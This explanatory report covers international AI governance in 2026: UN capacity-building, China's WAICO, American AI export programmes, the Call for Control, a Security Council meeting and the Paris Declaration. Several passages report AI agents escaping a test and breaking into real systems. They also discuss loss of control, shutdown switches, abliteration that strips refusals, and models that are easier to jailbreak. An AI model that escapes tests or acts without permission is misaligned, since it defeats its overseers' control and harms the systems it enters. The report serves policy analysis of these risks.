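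The network formally began in Geneva on 5 July, when representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed its cooperation framework. Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) notes that a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai was a founding member and helped coordinate the launch. Less than two weeks later, Guterres said more than 20 countries had nominated centres. The Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin describes itself as the first German research institute to join.

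Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" listing the services it can provide. A university in Senegal might offer a course in French, for instance, and a centre in Guinea could ask for it. The members are also writing a guide for countries that want to set up their first centre.

Most of the results members report come from their own national programmes. A Saudi centre aims to train 25,000 women around the world in three years with a 26-hour online course that leads to a Microsoft certificate. In the first year, 29,000 people registered and 6,000 from 86 countries finished. The centre also reports a completion rate of 89%, which must exclude most registrants, since only about a fifth of them finished. India offers foreign officials about 10,000 fully funded training places a year, a few of them in AI, under a scheme that dates from 1964.

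The network may help more people find these useful programmes, but they would exist without it, and training is the cheapest of the six components to share. The network also plans to promote open computing infrastructure but has not announced how much its members would provide.

The UN Secretariat also offers some direct help. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies planned to launch an interactive "blueprint" for national AI strategies on 21 September, according to its *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026). The blueprint guides a government from its first decision to a costed strategy. Lesotho was to be the first country to use it, starting with how to get computing power when electricity and water are scarce.

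### The Scientific Panel's first report

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution encourages donors to support both, partly by paying for travel by delegates from developing countries, and calls for donors' contributions to be public.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. Its 40 members began a three-year term in February 2026. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel's report makes no policy recommendations. The co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise its evidence.

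In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. It also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. The panel warned that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late.

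According to Brookings, the panel concluded that the divide comes from differences in the ability to influence how AI develops, so access to the finished technology is not enough. A country could give every school a chatbot and still have no say in which languages it handles well or what it refuses to do. The fund's minimum capacity would help with languages, since local engineers could adapt an open model. It would help only slightly with refusals, because developers in other countries set the safeguards on the most capable models.

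The panel also writes shorter briefs between its yearly reports. One in September covered the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, as noted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council discussed the risks of frontier AI in the same month.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international forum on AI to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in any discussion of AI. At the opening he named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his four priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

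The United States sent a White House adviser to the Dialogue, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Experts who discussed the meeting at a Brookings event found it broadly encouraging but abstract. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The six months of consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. But two digital rights organisations, CCG and GNI (2026), urged the Dialogue to take the Global Fund forward and to draw up a plan for capacity-building in individual countries.

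### Do capacity and safety compete?

Efforts to widen access to AI probably compete with work on safety, because ministers have limited time and money. Time spent debating a computing fund, for example, leaves less for discussing dangerous models. In the summit texts, the passages on frontier risk shrank as the passages on access grew. Wider access also brings some danger of its own, for example when a government installs AI agents in its tax office but has no one able to supervise them.

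Poorer countries may fear that rich countries will use safety as a reason to keep AI to themselves, or will write testing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. A health minister in a country with too few doctors may also reasonably see the lack of AI as a more urgent danger than the risks of using it.

The opposing view is that a country cannot have safe AI without capacity. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes Guterres, who argued in Geneva that when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology". Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, thinks the roadmap for managing the risks already exists. Even if that is right, many governments lack the staff to follow it. In the safety institutes' language tests, safeguards were usually weaker outside English, which also supports the view that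 safety depends on capacity.

The rankings conflict less than they appear to, because a government can put capacity-building first without rejecting safety, and most governments have no frontier developer to regulate.

The cost of including safety would also be modest. Ten testers paid $60,000 a year each would cost a country $2.4 million over four years, about 7% of its $32.6 million share of the fund. They could check whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in the local language before hospitals start using it, though they could not examine a frontier model as thoroughly as Britain's institute does.

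AI safety and capacity-building probably compete more for attention at summits than for money. Whether capacity-building makes the world safer depends mostly on what it funds.

### How much of the help concerns safety

So far, rather little of the UN's AI capacity-building addresses safety. None of the six components of Guterres's minimum capacity is a testing team or an incident-response office. His report calls for officials to learn enough about risk and human rights to write sound rules, and for countries to experiment safely, but a fund that followed it could meet every target without training anyone to evaluate a model. The network's announced plans concern training, computing and knowledge-sharing, although the Fudan centre has taught modules on "security governance".

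Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in November 2026 that many countries cannot test AI models developed elsewhere or prepare for computer security breaches. He cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, compared with six in low-income countries (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

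The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres came closer there to treating safety as a form of capacity when he asked governments to start discussing a framework for managing AI risk, with common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply them. Gill described the framework as something on which countries could build their own safety institutions, rather than a treaty or regulation. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres wanted governments to develop the framework within a year.

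The day before the summit, the scientific panel released a brief on capacity-building that recommends the kind of work ten local testers could do. The panel stresses the value of countries testing AI in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted more than testing. When asked, she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of sale. Such a switch would be of little use to a government without people trained to recognise an emergency.

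The summit had no negotiated outcome, but its Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, which would make money from the Global Fund more useful. Ten small states with 160 chips each could run one shared centre with 1,600, and employ one team of engineers to maintain it instead of ten.

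## Chinese and American offers of AI capacity to other countries

The UN's proposed fund for AI capacity has no money, but China and the United States, which hold most of the world's AI computing power, are making their own offers. China offers training places, open models and a seat in a new organisation in Shanghai. The United States mostly offers to sell American chips, cloud services and models, and to help buyers with finance and technical staff.

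### China's plans and its new organisation

In September 2024, a few months after the General Assembly adopted the Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building, China presented an action plan covering infrastructure, training and security. A Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao (2026) describes the work under the 2025 plan as a mix of open models, training, digital infrastructure and industrial projects. Both plans are statements of Chinese policy and give other countries no legal claim to assistance.

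Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai that July. No country formally announced it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Others followed within weeks, and by 9 November China counted 38 founding members, Cao and Sun (2026) reported for Xinhua.

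SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the first 37 countries in WAICO. Sixteen are listed under Asia, including Russia, thirteen under Africa, five under Latin America and the Caribbean, and three under Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India or any G7 country. Kenya is the only one that belongs to the network of AI safety institutes.

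### What the founding agreement provides

Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, reviews the main articles governing WAICO. The organization has four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, to expand cooperation in an open and "non-discriminatory" environment, to narrow the AI divide, and to address AI's risks together. Its work is limited to civilian AI. Its functions include building capacity, conducting joint research, aligning national rules and technical standards, and providing a platform that matches supply with demand among members.

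Suppose the fisheries ministry in Mozambique, a founding member, wants software that forecasts where fish will be. It might use the platform to find a Chinese or Malaysian company that already sells such software. As Magliveras describes the agreement, the organisation's functions include matching the ministry with the company but not paying for the software.

WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council decides by consensus if possible. Otherwise, it needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, with at least two-thirds of all members attending. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could pass a decision. China has no veto under these rules, though it hosts the organisation and is by far its strongest member in AI.

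Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has a separate class for the least developed countries. The Council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, so long as the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. WAICO can earn revenue from joint projects too. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

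The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and three days later the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. The agreement then needed two more ratifications and the organisation was still being set up, so the agreement is probably not yet in force. Magliveras worries about the low threshold because, with three members, two would be a quorum and could take decisions alone, which would make a supposedly global organisation look like a bilateral arrangement.

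The members aim to promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI, but Magliveras describes no duty to test models, report incidents or hold back a dangerous system. The Council might adopt such rules later, and Magliveras thinks it could produce legally binding principles without another treaty. For now, the agreement's binding provisions mostly concern how the organisation runs.

### What China has promised to deliver

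The easiest promise to quantify is 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists them among the results of the July conference. If they were divided equally among WAICO's other 37 founding members, each would get about 135. Depending on the length of the courses, that could be enough to staff several ministries with people who know the basics.

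President Xi Jinping also promised cooperation centres with other regions and an AI weather-warning system, according to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from a think tank in Bratislava. One of the experts, Veronika Blablová, thinks WAICO looks mostly like a way to group things China already does with individual countries. Her reading seems right so far, because a country can download a Chinese model or send an official on a Chinese course without WAICO.

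### The American AI Exports Program

American officials call their product a "stack", meaning everything from chips and data centres to models and the applications that run on them. The programme dates from July 2025, and Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, added three initiatives to it at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes them:

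- **National Champions Initiative.** The Commerce Department will include a partner country's leading AI companies in the package it buys. A Kenyan company that makes speech recognition for Swahili, for example, could supply that part of an American system in Nairobi.
- **Tech Prosperity Corps.** The Peace Corps will send volunteers with technical skills to help partners put AI to work in public services.
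- **World Bank fund.** The Treasury is starting a fund to help countries overcome obstacles to adopting AI.

Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* explains that several American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, will provide export finance. This finance can let a country make a large purchase that it cannot pay for at once, but the country must still pay eventually unless the finance is a grant.

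Companies had submitted 78 applications to the US AI export programme by July, three times as many as the government had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials warned at the same time that the Commerce and State departments were short of staff. In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia, groups of companies that each offer a package. These consortia get priority in export reviews, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). By then the programme had been renamed "SI Exports", in line with Trump's preference for "super intelligence". Applications for specific sales abroad were due to open on 30 November, according to the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe (2026), so it is too early to judge the programme by what it has delivered.

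The largest recent deal is with Qatar, a rich country that hardly needs aid. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) puts the value of the advanced chips that American companies may now export there at tens of billions of dollars, several times the target for the UN's proposed fund. The two sums are for different things, since Qatar is a customer, but they show how much the American offer depends on a country's ability to pay.

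Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, criticise the programme on grounds of American strategy. They want the administration to use it as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Their criticism also matters to poor countries, because companies need little encouragement to sell chips in the Gulf but would probably not sell them to Lesotho without public money.

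The American government also restricts who can buy AI chips. A November 2026 rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Some WAICO members, such as Russia and Iran, are under such embargoes, so they have no American alternative to the Chinese offer.

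### Pax Silica and the statement on AI opportunity

Pax Silica is a group of countries that want secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration that encourages partnership across the technology supply chain. As Brookings reports, ten partners joined at its second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24:

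| Region | New partners in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Europe | The EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands |
| Latin America | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama |
| Central Asia | Kazakhstan |

Taiwan endorsed the principles separately. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours a "pro-growth approach" to AI. Signing it was politically easy for most governments, since nearly all want growth.

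Pax Silica has modest funding. In July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, for a total of at most $150 million. The agreements are meant to fund a system that certifies shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals and records where they came from. The first trial will be with Panama's ports and customs. If it works, Panama would clear such cargo faster, and other members could adopt the system later. In August the department also launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

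In return, the United States wants supplies that do not run through China. By July it had signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals, IANS reported, and a State Department official said they help secure resources for American companies. A country with lithium or rare earths therefore has much more to trade than one with no minerals, factories or useful port.

### The offers side by side

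| | China's training and WAICO | American AI Exports Program | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a partner gets | Training places, a matching platform, a vote in the Council | American technology to buy, with finance and volunteers | A place in allied supply chains and perhaps faster customs |
| What it gives | Annual contributions and a year's notice before leaving | Payment, and reliance on American suppliers and export rules | Political support and, in some cases, minerals |
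| Legal form | A treaty, once in force | An American government programme leading to sales | A non-binding declaration |
| On safety | A shared purpose | Controls on who may buy chips | Tracking of goods |

China has chosen the firmer legal form, but it made its concrete promises, such as the training places, in speeches and conference announcements. The United States offers more hardware and asks for more money.

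Both offers include little of the kind of safety work that the Seoul ministers had in mind. American export controls and the shipping records could help keep chips away from smugglers, but they don't show whether a model gives dangerous medical advice or helps someone make a toxin. None of Kratsios's three initiatives is about testing either. A partner country that wanted its own testers would probably have to ask China to set aside some training places for that work, or the United States to assign some volunteers to it.

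### Kazakhstan joins both, and Malaysia builds on Chinese technology

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June 2026. Three weeks later its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Kazakhstan has also nominated a centre for the UN's training network and has a seat on a new AI commission that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched in July.

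Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went to Shanghai, where he praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guests at a ceremony are expected to praise the host, so Kazakhstan's membership of the American group is better evidence of what its government thinks. The government apparently sees no need to choose between the two.

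Joining both groups is sensible for a country between two large suppliers. Pax Silica may bring Kazakhstan buyers for its minerals, while WAICO may bring training and Chinese partners. But neither group's announcements mention any chips, training places or loans that Kazakhstan has received as a result of joining. If it wants to put American chips in a data centre that Chinese engineers help to run, American officials could make it choose between the two suppliers.

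Malaysia, a founding member of WAICO, already uses Chinese AI technology. Yao reports that the Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud runs its AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and on open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Malaysia's national models-as-a-service platform and its national laboratory for training AI specialists have adapted open models from another Chinese company, Z.ai.

Yao calls this the first "sovereign full-stack AI ecosystem" in Southeast Asia. "Sovereign" fairly describes the data, which Malaysian organisations control, and the models, which they can alter. It fits the chips less well, since Malaysia would need China for replacements. The project is evidence of what Chinese technology can offer a middle-income country. It is not evidence of what WAICO can do for poor countries, because Malaysia is not poor and companies supplied the technology before WAICO was in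 force.

### Is capacity a means of influence?

Critics of China expect it to gain influence more through routine work than through formal rules. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 points out that an institution can train officials, set standards and build networks until its habits become accepted practice. Caster fears that WAICO will make state control of information look normal, and that members will then promote it in more important forums. Blablová thinks the members could also become a standing group that supports China's positions at the UN.

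The Chinese reply is that cooperation should build abilities that partners can keep. Yao wants it to go beyond equipment sales and short courses to local computing, models for neglected languages and safety evaluation tools, without creating "new forms of technological dependency". António Guterres gave WAICO some support by attending the signing, and he told the conference that every country needs a say.

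China makes a similar charge against the United States, describing American controls on chips and models as attempts to preserve technological hegemony, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. Scott and Pan report a more practical worry among Europeans and other partners of the United States, who fear a "kill switch" by which Washington could shut down their AI systems to win a diplomatic dispute. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has repeatedly criticised large technology companies' hold on AI, and his government plans to spend about $4 billion over four years on Brazil's own AI.

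The United States replies that partners can build "sovereign" systems on American technology. Under the exports programme, sensitive data would stay inside the partner's borders, and the White House argues that including local companies "directly strengthens and builds domestic AI capabilities". This addresses the worry about data better than the worry about being cut off, because a hospital that stores its patient records locally could still lose access to the American model that processes them.

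Events in 2026 made that worry more credible. On 1 July Cameron Kerry of Brookings argued that an American embargo on Anthropic's latest models had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting AI. In September the White House had new models withheld from Britain's testers for 17 days. Blablová concludes that China may now look like a more predictable partner than the United States, a view that a minister planning a ten-year project could reasonably share.

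How exposed a partner is depends more on what it receives than on which government offers it.

| What the partner uses | If the supplier's government ends the supply |
|---|---|
| A closed model over the internet | It stops at once |
| Rented computing power abroad | It stops at once |
| Chips in a local data centre | They keep working, but spare parts and newer chips do not arrive |
| An open model on local computers | It keeps working, without updates |
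| Trained local staff | They stay, unless a better job tempts them away |

By this measure, China's emphasis on open models and training leaves a partner less exposed than a subscription to a closed American model would. But a country that buys Chinese cloud services would be just as exposed as one that buys American ones, and American chips in a local data centre are safer than either. Open models also carry a commercial risk. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that Chinese companies earn very little from models that anyone can download, and may lack the money to keep up. If they do, the free models could stop improving.

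Scott and Pan think the United States should offer a stack that combines its own technology with that of its allies, so that no partner depends on one country for everything. A partner can also reduce its dependence on its own by buying chips from the United States or China, keeping an open model from the other in reserve, and training staff to work with both. This costs more than a single package, and a very small country may not have enough engineers to manage it.

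Downloading an open model makes a country less dependent on its supplier, because nobody can switch the model off. But this also means the developer cannot withdraw it after discovering that it helps people make weapons. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. She argues that WAICO could make AI safer well beyond China if it encouraged stricter tests of the models its members use. Scott and Pan likewise want exported American and allied systems to meet safety standards that the partners help to write. A buyer could make safety tests a condition of the purchase, but most of the countries on WAICO's list would need outside testers to run them.

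## The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration of autumn 2026

While China and the United States competed to supply other countries with AI, some of those countries turned their attention back to the dangers of frontier models. Groups of governments issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026 and the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security in November. Both followed the July break-in by AI agents that had escaped from a test. The two texts are not legally binding, and the United States and China signed neither.

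### Three requests from twenty countries

Norway and Finland led the Call, which the Finnish president published on 21 September as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is about a page long. The leaders who signed it observe that capable AI systems have recently bypassed testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. They want AI to stay under human control, and they make three requests, each to a different group.

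The leaders ask companies for "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for the evaluators to assess the risks. This is firmer than the summit declarations, but the request should be addressed to governments, because only they can make testing mandatory. Companies can only choose to test their own models. The leaders do not promise to require testing, although most of them could propose such a law at home.

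The leaders ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". The last item is capacity-building for safety, which the six components of the UN's proposed minimum do not include. The leaders do not say who would pay for it.

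Finally, they ask UN members to build on what already exists and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Governments have not agreed on any such thresholds, and the plan ministers made in Seoul in 2024 to define them has lapsed. The new institution would therefore have to start by defining them.

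The leaders also want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Oversight could easily widen that gap. If every country required a local safety test before its hospitals could use a model, Germany could do the tests in weeks, while Moldova might wait years for people qualified to do them. The requested shared evaluation would partly solve this problem, because Moldova could rely on tests done by others.

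### Who signed the Call, and who did not

Twenty-two leaders signed on behalf of 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which helps explain why *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) counted 22 countries. Eleven of the countries are European, from Iceland to Moldova. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa asked for controls on frontier models even though they are also founding members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

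The Call remained open to other leaders, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign that any had added their names. Britain, France and Japan are not on the list of signatories. All three signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks after the Call, however, and the Declaration cites the Call as part of its groundwork, so they probably had no strong objection to it.

The American absence is easy to explain because, in the same week, President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026). China's absence is harder to explain, since the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, which is roughly what the Call's third request describes. Chinese officials may not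 have wanted to join a text that a mostly European group had already written.

### The Security Council takes up loss of control

France, which held the UN Security Council's presidency that month, convened a ministerial meeting on frontier AI on 23 September, two days after the Call. The Council's first formal meeting on AI, in July 2023, covered the technology's risks and benefits in general, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. The Center on International Cooperation calls the 2026 meeting the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

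The Council deals with threats to international peace and security, so France had to argue that frontier AI is one. It said AI makes it easier to get expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that is "dual-use", meaning it can serve peaceful or harmful ends. A small armed group that once needed a trained chemist might now need only a good enough model. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, added that AI's abilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control them. He urged governments to write common rules within the UN.

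The great advantage of taking the issue to the Council is that it can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member. But any of its five permanent members can veto them, and three of the five gave very different answers to France.

| Country | Position in the Council |
|---|---|
| United States | Fast progress is no reason to pause, and dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" |
| China | The UN should be the main channel, and countries should soon agree on a global framework with broad support |
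| Russia | Each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus |

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also wanted better emergency response and cross-border coordination, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology that force other countries to choose sides, a complaint clearly aimed at Washington. He also invited more countries to join the Shanghai organisation. Nothing in Xinhua's account suggests that China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. China risks little by supporting global governance in principle as long as the United States is certain to block it.

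The meeting was a briefing, so members did not have to negotiate a text. The four invited speakers were more specific than the ministers. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what they asked for:

- Yoshua Bengio, the scientific panel's co-chair, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities.
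- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as well as systems that let states verify each other's commitments.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that the agents broke into in July, suggested that developers should have to share full "agent traces", the records of every step an agent took.

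Bengio also called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Executives have an interest in saying this because common standards would also apply to their competitors. But all four speakers wanted better incident reporting, the subject on which the Paris Declaration was most cautious.

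### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to

Nine states and nine companies signed the declaration on 9 November. The states are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Dutch government published the text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

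Unlike the Paris summit statement of February 2025, which barely touched on frontier risk, this text names specific dangers, including misuse in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over models that act on their own or pursue the wrong goals. Britain refused to sign the 2025 statement, saying it lacked practical clarity and avoided hard questions about security, so its signature here is consistent with that objection.

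The declaration has three main parts. The signatories use "commit" or "agree" for some promises, "recognise" or "acknowledge" for others, and leave several matters open.

| Part | Committed | Recognised | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation | Set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a public repository | The network of safety institutes can help make results comparable and available across regions | What goes into the repository, which "could" include testing tools and results |
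| Responsibility | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or accept; companies disclose known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and install shutdown mechanisms | Laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders; people can strip the safeguards from open models | Which incentives governments should use to encourage safe design |
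| Incidents and early warning | Share information and work on reporting and early warning; governments offer whistleblowers safe, confidential channels | Existing reporting arrangements need strengthening, with a common way to classify incidents | Whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what it would cover |

The promise to publish findings in a standard format is among the most useful, because outsiders can check whether it has been kept. Sierra Leone has no frontier developer and few people who test models. If its health ministry were considering a medical chatbot, an official could look up the underlying model's scores in British and Japanese tests and compare them directly. However, the declaration sets no date for the first publication, and whoever did the test decides which findings are sensitive.

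The promise to comply with safety standards requires a company to follow only those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. In a country whose authorities have done neither, a company can comply without changing its practices.

The signatories commit to early warning systems for incidents and call rapid alerts "essential", but in the next paragraph they only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Suppose an agent that a Canadian company is testing escapes the company's control at night and starts interfering with the cranes in the port of Rotterdam. Both governments and perhaps the company have signed the declaration, but it does not specify whom Canada should call in The Hague or how quickly. They would have to use whatever computer security contacts they already had.

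The declaration is also vague about who has promised what. Several commitments bind "policy makers, researchers and developers" together, but only heads of state and government and company chiefs signed, and none of them signed for the researchers. If the groups fail to keep a shared promise, each can say it was waiting for the others.

### The companies' promises on shutdown and outside testing

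The nine companies promised "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop a model's operations "within their control", including while they are training it or using it only inside the company. Many safety promises apply only once a model goes on sale, so including internal use is an improvement. The promise would cover a case like July's, in which the agents were still in a test.

The companies promised to have a switch but did not agree on when to use it. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The Paris promise sets no such condition, and "restrictions" and "pauses" count as well as full shutdowns. A company could let a misbehaving agent run for a week because it considered the test too valuable to stop, without breaking the promise.

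The words "within their control" exclude copies of open models that others have downloaded. The developer of an open model also cannot prevent "abliteration", which edits the model itself to remove its tendency to refuse requests. The companies acknowledge that risk but insist that open models benefit research and safety.

The companies promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now gives outside testers two days with a model can continue to do so. The leaders who signed the Call had asked for mandatory testing and sufficient access, and the companies agreed to neither. They did promise, without such conditions, to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.

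Companies already publish some of this through the Hiroshima process, which comes first in the declaration's list of earlier efforts. The G7 started it in 2023 under Japan's presidency and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies fill in a long questionnaire on how they identify risks, test their models, protect them from theft and deal with incidents. The OECD publishes the answers, which readers can use to compare companies' procedures, but does not audit them. Publishing comparable test results, as the Paris signatories have promised, would give readers more information, because a procedure can seem sound and still miss a dangerous ability.

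The Canadian technology site BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. No Chinese company signed either. The declaration still covers part of the American industry, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. But if the US government told them to withhold test results from foreign partners, as it did with new models in September, the voluntary declaration would not protect companies that refused.

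### What a verifying institution would have to do

The institution that the Call's leaders want to explore would go well beyond the Paris Declaration. Setting standards would be the easiest of its three tasks, since the safety institutes have already begun to write them.

Convening states when a model crosses a threshold is harder. Suppose governments agree to meet whenever a model can shut down a national power grid without human help. Somebody must first turn that criterion into a test with a pass mark. The institution must then learn that such a model exists, preferably before its release, and its staff must examine a version without safeguards. It also needs a deadline for the meeting and a rule about who sees the result, because a report that helps grid operators would also help attackers. Finally, the states need something to decide at the meeting, which the Call does not specify.

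Verification is the hardest task, because the institution has to detect a developer that is hiding something. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a treaty might do this. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The treaty it proposes is therefore far more drastic than the Call, and would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. But a milder treaty would face many of the same practical problems.

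Their treaty limits the amount of computation that goes into training a model, which they measure in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The treaty's upper limit is low enough that nobody could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, though people could continue to use existing ones. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

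Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a small number of suppliers, so governments can track new ones from the factory. They would use sales records, intelligence, measurements of electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers to find existing ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

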